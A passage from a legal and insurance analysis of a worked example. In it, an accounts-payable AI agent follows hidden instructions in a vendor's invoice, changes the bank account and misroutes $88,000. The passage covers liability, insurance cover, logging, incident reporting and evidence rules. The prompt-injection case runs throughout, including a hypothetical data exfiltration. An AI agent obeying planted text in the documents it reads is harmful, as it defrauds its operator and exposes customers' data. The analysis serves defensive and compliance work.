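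The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) fits less naturally than wire fraud. Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or exceeded their authorization, and the attacker never logged in to the company's systems. But federal law also treats a person who deliberately causes someone else to commit a prohibited act as if they had committed it themselves, and prosecutors could argue that the attacker used the agent in this way. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, writes that criminals who profit from a bot's hacking could face charges under the CFAA.

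Proving intent is a serious obstacle to charging the developer or the deploying company. Johnson explains that under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized at the time. Nobody at OpenAI asked its agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the current act for such incidents. Ohm told senators that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment if they had described the actions of "OpenAI employees" instead of agents.

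Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argues that this defense weakens with each incident, because a company that has seen its agents hack others can no longer claim it didn't know they might. This argument strongly supports a finding of carelessness, and perhaps of recklessness, but intent is harder to prove this way. A manufacturer may know that some of its cars will crash without intending any particular crash. The Hawley-Murphy bill avoids this problem by requiring only recklessness or a lack of reasonable precautions. An intent requirement protects the deploying company in the invoice case, since nobody there meant the agent to exceed its authority.

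The act also allows victims to sue, but its definition of "loss" mainly covers the cost of investigating an attack and repairing computers. The company might recover what it spent on reconstructing the events but not the $88,000.

### Insurance against a deceived agent

Businesses usually insure against this kind of fraud through one of several clauses, which can be in a cyber policy or a crime policy:

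- *Cyber cover* pays mainly for responding to an attack, restoring data, lost income and claims by people whose data leaked. Stolen money may require an extra clause.
- *Computer fraud cover* pays when someone uses a computer to transfer the company's money fraudulently.
- *Funds transfer fraud cover* pays when a criminal sends the bank a payment order without the company's knowledge or consent.
- *Social engineering cover* pays when a criminal tricks an employee into sending money. Its limit is often much lower than the others.

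Insurers wrote most of this wording for deceived people and hacked computers, and courts have disagreed about cases in between. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a manufacturer paid about $834,000 to a criminal who emailed new bank details in a vendor's name. The Sixth Circuit held that the computer fraud clause in the manufacturer's policy covered the loss. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), the Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim because it considered the fraudulent email only incidental to the payment. Apache's staff had called to confirm the new account, but used the phone number on the criminals' letter.

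*Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis* (2021) is the closest case to E6. Employees approved about $1 million in payments to someone posing as a vendor. The company's computer fraud clause had a $1 million limit but covered only transfers made without its knowledge or consent. The Fifth Circuit held that the employees had known about the transfers, even though they had misunderstood who would receive the money. The company got only $100,000, the limit of its social engineering cover.

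An insurer could use the same reasoning to argue that the computer fraud clause does not apply because the controller approved the payment. It could then argue that the social engineering clause does not apply either, because the attacker's text deceived a program and no employee had read it. The company would reply that the attacker deceived the controller through the false summary at E5. Whether that reply succeeds depends on the clause's wording, for example whether it requires an employee to rely on a message from someone posing as the vendor. If the company let the agent pay without approval, the computer fraud clause would fit better and the social engineering clause worse. A company that gives an agent access to payments should ask its insurer for a written amendment that treats instructions to the agent like instructions to an employee.

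Many social engineering clauses also require the company to confirm changed bank details by calling a known number. The company in the invoice case made no call before E4, so the insurer could refuse to pay even if the rest of the clause applied.

Suppose a claim succeeds under a clause with an invented $10,000 deductible and $50,000 limit. After the deductible, $78,000 of the loss remains, so the insurer pays the full $50,000 and the company still bears $38,000. The insurer can then normally take over the company's claim against the agent supplier, a right called *subrogation*. The $24,000 cap still applies, because the insurer's claim is no better than the company's was. If the policy and state law let the company take the whole $24,000 first, its final loss would be $14,000, before legal costs.

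### AI exclusions and new AI policies

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, wrote the exclusions. The broadest covers injury, property damage and advertising-related claims that arise from generative AI, and narrower versions cover only some of these. General liability policies pay for claims by other people, so they would not have covered the company's stolen $88,000 anyway. The exclusions could matter if the agent's actions injured somebody or violated a person's privacy. Some insurers have proposed wider exclusions for other policies, so the company should check its cyber and crime cover for similar wording at each renewal.

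Insurers also sell cover specifically for AI, but policies described this way cover different losses. Coalition, a cyber insurer, added a clause in 2024 that includes fraudulent payment instructions sent using deepfakes or other AI. The clause clearly covers a criminal who uses AI to deceive an employee, which is a different event from an agent obeying hidden text in an ordinary PDF. Armilla, which launched a product with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. An agent that had always been equally easy to deceive might not qualify, because its performance had not fallen. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its insurance for agents to an audit standard that includes tests against deliberate attacks, which is closer to the risk in the invoice case.

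### Proof of cause for an insurer

An insurer may need to know why the agent changed the account, unlike a court dividing the loss between the company and its vendor. Fraud cover would normally apply to a planted instruction or a forged account number, but not to an agent that copied the wrong number by mistake. A policy for poor AI performance might cover the mistake but exclude crime. If a company holds both policies from different insurers, each insurer could attribute the loss to the cause that the other covers.

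The company generally has to prove that its loss falls within the cover, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. In a US civil case, the standard of proof is usually "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. Reruns like the invented ones described earlier would be good evidence that the hidden text was necessary for the payment. Even on their least favorable reading, that probability was just over 50%, though a court would also weigh the other evidence. Fraud clauses often require a "direct" loss as well, so the insurer may argue that the controller's approval broke the causal chain between the invoice and the payment.

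An insurer will probably ask for the original invoice, the record of the account change, the approval screen, the bank's confirmation and proof of any call to the vendor. Policies set deadlines for reporting a loss and submitting this evidence, and a company that waits for a supplier's logs could miss those deadlines. The company should report the loss at once, list the cause as unknown if it hasn't been established, and add the test results later.

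The company should also check what it told the insurer when it bought the policy. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy because the customer had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra login step. The two sides then agreed to void the policy. A company that wrote "we phone vendors before changing bank details" on its application, and then let an agent change them without a call, could lose its cover in the same way. The gateway's entry for E4, which has an empty approval field, would be the insurer's best evidence.

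## Legal duties to keep records and report incidents

In addition to any records their insurance policies require, some companies must keep records by law and report certain incidents within days or even hours. The laws that apply to the invoice agent depend more on the company's business and the data the agent handles than on the use of AI. A furniture maker that uses the agent to pay its bills may have no legal duty to log what the agent read, but a hospital must log its agent's activity in patients' records.

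### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging rules cover only systems that it classifies as *high-risk*. Article 12, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists required log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The supplier of a high-risk invoice agent could therefore argue that a log naming each tool call is enough, even if it leaves out the text of the invoice.

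Article 19 requires the *provider*, here the agent supplier, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deploying company, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Logs kept for six months would still be available for a fraud discovered after 23 days, but they could be deleted before a lawsuit begins, because a vendor in most US states has four years to sue for the price of goods.

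Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a *serious incident* to the national authority. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report within 15 days of it or the deploying company becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deploying company that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

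In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A type of system on sale before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

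The Omnibus left the start date of Article 73 at August 2, 2026. But it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 does not apply to any systems yet. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the postponed dates for incident reports as well.

An ordinary accounts-payable agent will usually be outside these rules even after 2027. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement, and credit assessment of individuals, but not paying vendors' bills. The rules could apply if the company also had the agent do other work, such as deciding which private customers get credit or evaluating employees' performance. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, noted in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, may help with borderline cases. The Omnibus also includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify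 AI systems, but this listing does not make an agent high-risk.

### Rules that apply with or without AI

Most of the duties that could apply to the invoice case are older than AI agents. The table compares five of them with the AI Act. The last column is about E2, when the agent read the invoice.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must keep | How long | Does it reach the text read at E2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
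| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Automatic event logs | At least six months, once the rules apply | Not expressly |
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 13(b), and Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | Public companies | Accurate books, and evidence that financial controls work | No single period; outside auditors keep their audit papers for seven years | No, mainly the payment and its approval |
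| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Ledgers, bills and business communications | Three or six years, depending on the record | Yes, if the firm saves the original invoice |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health-care providers, health insurers and their contractors | Records of activity in systems with electronic patient data | Six years for required documentation; no stated period for raw logs | No |
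| PCI DSS, Requirement 10 | Businesses that handle payment-card data | Records of access to card data, and security events | 12 months, the latest three immediately available | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial firms | Logs of access, changes and system activity; a record of incidents | A period the firm sets according to risk | Not expressly |

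For a public company, the main issue is authorization. Section 13(b) requires internal controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization, and nobody in management authorized the change of account at E4. Auditors judge a weak control by the misstatement it could allow, so an agent that can change any vendor's bank details may be a serious weakness even at a company for which $88,000 is trivial. In 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on nine public companies that had lost nearly $100 million in total to emails from people posing as executives or vendors. The SEC brought no charges but warned companies to consider such frauds when designing their controls.

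PCI DSS, an industry standard that card companies enforce through contracts, matters if the agent also handles customers' card payments. It would not apply to a bank transfer like E7. The standard forbids businesses that accept cards from storing a card's security code after authorization, even in encrypted form, so a log with the full text of every prompt could break the standard if a prompt contains one.

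Of the rules in the table, only Rule 17a-4 clearly applies to the invoice, because it covers both bills and incoming business communications. Tax law also requires most businesses to keep invoices, but a scan or printout is often enough, and neither would contain the hidden text. No rule in the table clearly requires a company to save the exact text the model received, so a company could comply with all six and still be unable to find out why its agent changed the account.

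### Reporting deadlines

In the basic invoice case, the company probably has no deadline for reporting to a regulator. Its agent isn't high-risk, and a loss of $88,000 is too small to matter to most public companies' investors. If the company were a bank or payment firm under DORA, the loss would normally fall below the €100,000 threshold for economic impact, although the cost of the investigation also counts toward it. The company more urgently needs to contact its bank, its insurer and the police.

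An exception applies if the vendor is self-employed, because their bank details are then personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a *personal data breach* to include unlawful alteration as well as disclosure, so the change at E4 could be a breach even though nothing leaked.

Suppose the hidden text also made the agent email the attacker a file of customers' names and addresses, and that some of those customers live in the EU. Suppose too that all three reporting regimes apply to the company. The times in the table are invented.

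| Date and time | What happens | Resulting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, December 28, 10:00 | The vendor's reminder arrives, and the company discovers the misdirected payment | None yet for the leak |
| Tuesday, December 29, 15:00 | An investigator finds the email with the customer file | GDPR notice by Friday, January 1, 15:00 |
| December 29, 18:00 | The company classifies the leak as a major incident under DORA | First DORA notice by 22:00 the same day |
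| December 29, 22:00 | The company sends the first DORA notice | Intermediate report by January 1, 22:00; final report within a month after that |
| Monday, January 4 | Management decides that the leak is material to investors | SEC filing by Friday, January 8 |

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the company must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Weekends and holidays count, which is why the deadline in the example falls on New Year's Day. If the company notifies the authority late, it must explain the delay. It must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version is in force.

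Under DORA, a financial firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Some firms have until noon on the next working day if a deadline falls on a weekend or holiday.

Under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K, a public company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. The deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, but it must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

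US states have their own laws on data breaches. Since January 2026, California has generally required companies to tell affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach.

### Why the clock can start before the cause is known

On December 29, the company knows that a file left, but not whether the agent obeyed the hidden text or attached the wrong file by mistake. The GDPR deadline runs in either case, because it depends on what happened to the data, whatever the cause. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, a company counts as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly to establish this, but it may not wait for the results of counterfactual reruns.

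Authorities want early reports so that they can warn others before the same attack reaches them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting under the AI Act as an early warning system for harmful patterns. Article 73 requires an immediate report once there is a "reasonable likelihood" that the AI system caused the incident. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect the later search for causes until it has informed the authorities. Its first report can be incomplete, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. The GDPR also lets a company provide information in stages, and DORA leaves the root cause to the final report.

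An early incident report can hurt the company in court if it names the wrong cause. If the company writes that "a prompt injection caused the leak" and reruns of the agent then point to an ordinary error, its opponents will quote the first report. The company should list the cause as unknown until it has established it.

If the agent supplier processes the data on the company's behalf and notices the leak first, it must tell the company without undue delay. Under the Board's guidelines, the company counts as aware once the supplier tells it, so the contract should set a deadline in hours for that message. An unread warning in the company's own gateway is a greater legal risk, because the company is also expected under the GDPR to have measures for detecting breaches promptly. Saying that nobody knew may therefore not be enough.

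### Limits on keeping prompts and employee activity

Data-protection law limits how much of an agent's input a company can keep, even though investigators would like to have all of it. The GDPR allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. An invoice agent's prompts may contain customers' names and home addresses, or a forwarded email that mentions an employee's sick leave. The company can't keep all of this indefinitely just because it might need it someday.

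The GDPR sets no maximum retention period in months, so the company has to choose and justify one. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. But that period does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise, and a company whose agent is not high-risk cannot cite it to justify keeping logs. Such a company would usually rely on its *legitimate interests* in detecting fraud and defending legal claims, and would have to weigh them against the interests of the people in the log. The company can much more easily justify keeping the full text of a run for several years if the agent changed bank details than if it only sorted mail.

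A customer can ask the company to delete their data, but the company may keep any data it needs for a legal claim. It can therefore keep the $88,000 invoice and related records, but not a whole year's prompts.

The audit trail also records how employees work. It would show that the controller took five minutes to approve the payment, and a year of entries would show how fast each controller works and how often each one refuses a payment. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his messages on a work account and dismissed him. The court said national judges should consider whether the employee had advance notice, how far the monitoring went, what reasons the employer had and whether less intrusive means would have worked. In Germany, an employer with a works council also needs the council's agreement before introducing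 technology that can monitor staff.

Harmless test requests with a changed account number raise the same problem, because they create a record of who missed the change. The company should tell controllers beforehand that it runs these tests, and could report the results by approval screen instead of by person. It should also limit who can look up individual employees in the log, and for what reasons. US law generally gives employers more freedom, although California's privacy law covers employees of larger companies and forbids keeping their data longer than reasonably necessary.

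### Preserving evidence for a lawsuit

Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, US courts require it to preserve relevant evidence, even if its normal schedule calls for deletion. In the invoice case, this duty probably begins on December 28, when the company learns that it has paid a stranger and still owes the vendor. That day, the company should issue a *litigation hold*, an instruction to suspend automatic deletion of the records for this run and any related ones.

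Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure determines what happens if electronic records are lost anyway. Suppose the company forgets to suspend deletion, and on January 10 its system erases the approval screen from E5. A court would ask the following:

1. Did the company have a duty to preserve the screen when it disappeared? After December 28, it almost certainly did.
2. Did it fail to take reasonable steps? Leaving automatic deletion on would probably count as a failure.
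3. Can another copy replace it? If the agent supplier still has the screen, Rule 37(e) provides no sanction.
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the court can take measures to repair the harm, such as letting the vendor present evidence about the deletion.
5. Did the company intend to deprive the other side of the evidence? Only then can the court tell the jury to assume that the screen was unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against it.

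If the system had erased the screen on December 20, before anyone suspected a fraud, the company would probably face no sanction. Breaking a retention rule such as Rule 17a-4 doesn't automatically violate Rule 37(e), though the regulator can punish the breach. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

The duty to preserve records can extend to those a supplier holds, because courts generally treat documents as under a company's control if it has a legal right to obtain them. The company should therefore send its legal hold notice to the supplier, and its contract with the supplier should give it the right to a copy of the records.

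A court order can also override a supplier's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September. The order did not cover business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI stored none of their data.

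### Getting the log admitted as evidence

Before a US federal court considers the gateway's log, the company has to *authenticate* it by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the company claims. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) lets a party do this by describing a system and showing that it produces accurate results. For example, an engineer could explain how the gateway copies and timestamps each tool call.

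Since 2017, the engineer has often been able to do this in writing. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) allows the same for copies whose hash matches the original. The company must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the records. The law doesn't require a hash chain or an outside witness, but either would help if the vendor accused the company of editing the entry for E4. Authentication doesn't prove that an entry is true, so the vendor could still argue that the gateway's clock was wrong.

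A party may also object that a screenshot of the approval screen is fake, because anyone can now make a convincing one. Such objections are rare so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. The federal committee on evidence rules has drafted a Rule 901(c) for these disputes but has not approved it. Under the draft, a party that alleges an AI fake would first have to present some evidence that the item is fake, and the other side would then have to show that it is more likely than not genuine.

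*Hearsay* is a statement that a person made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. The items in the invoice case fare differently under this rule:

- The gateway's entry for E4 is normally not hearsay, because a program wrote it automatically. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit reached this result for a location marker that Google Earth had placed by itself.
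- The hidden text in the invoice is not hearsay if the company offers it to show what the agent received. A command such as "replace the account" is neither true nor false. A claim that the vendor has changed banks is false, and the company wants to prove that somebody made it, not that it is true.
- A note by an employee that "the vendor confirmed the new account by phone" is hearsay if the company uses it to prove the call. It can still come in under Rule 803(6), the exception for business records, if employees routinely make such notes at the time of the call.
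- A report that the company writes after December 28 with a lawsuit in mind often fails to qualify for that exception, because the writer had a reason to favor the company.

The agent's explanation of why it changed the account is harder to classify as evidence. It reads like testimony, but no person made the statement. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, committee chair Judge Jesse Furman (2026) writes that the hearsay rule probably does not fit AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee considers the reliability of such output closer to the problem of expert testimony.

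### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702, an expert's opinion must help the court, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. The committee worried that a party could avoid these tests by presenting an AI system's conclusion without an expert, so it proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply them to the AI's output. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* explains that the version the committee published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence", with an exception for basic scientific instruments.

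In public comments, some critics thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Commenters disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert or whether good results in unbiased tests of the AI system could be enough.

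In May 2026, the committee revised the rule instead of advancing it. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. It also requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. In June, the committee's parent body left the draft for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

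Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether it needs Rules 707 and 901(c). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

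Even if the rule took effect, it would probably not apply to the gateway's entry for E4. The entry records an AI agent's action, but ordinary code copied the account number, and a witness who reported the number would not be giving an expert opinion. The rule would matter for an AI system's conclusion that the hidden text caused the change. Under the current rules, the other side can object that nobody in court can explain how the AI reached that conclusion. A company that wants to prove the cause should bring an expert who ran the counterfactual tests and can answer questions about them.
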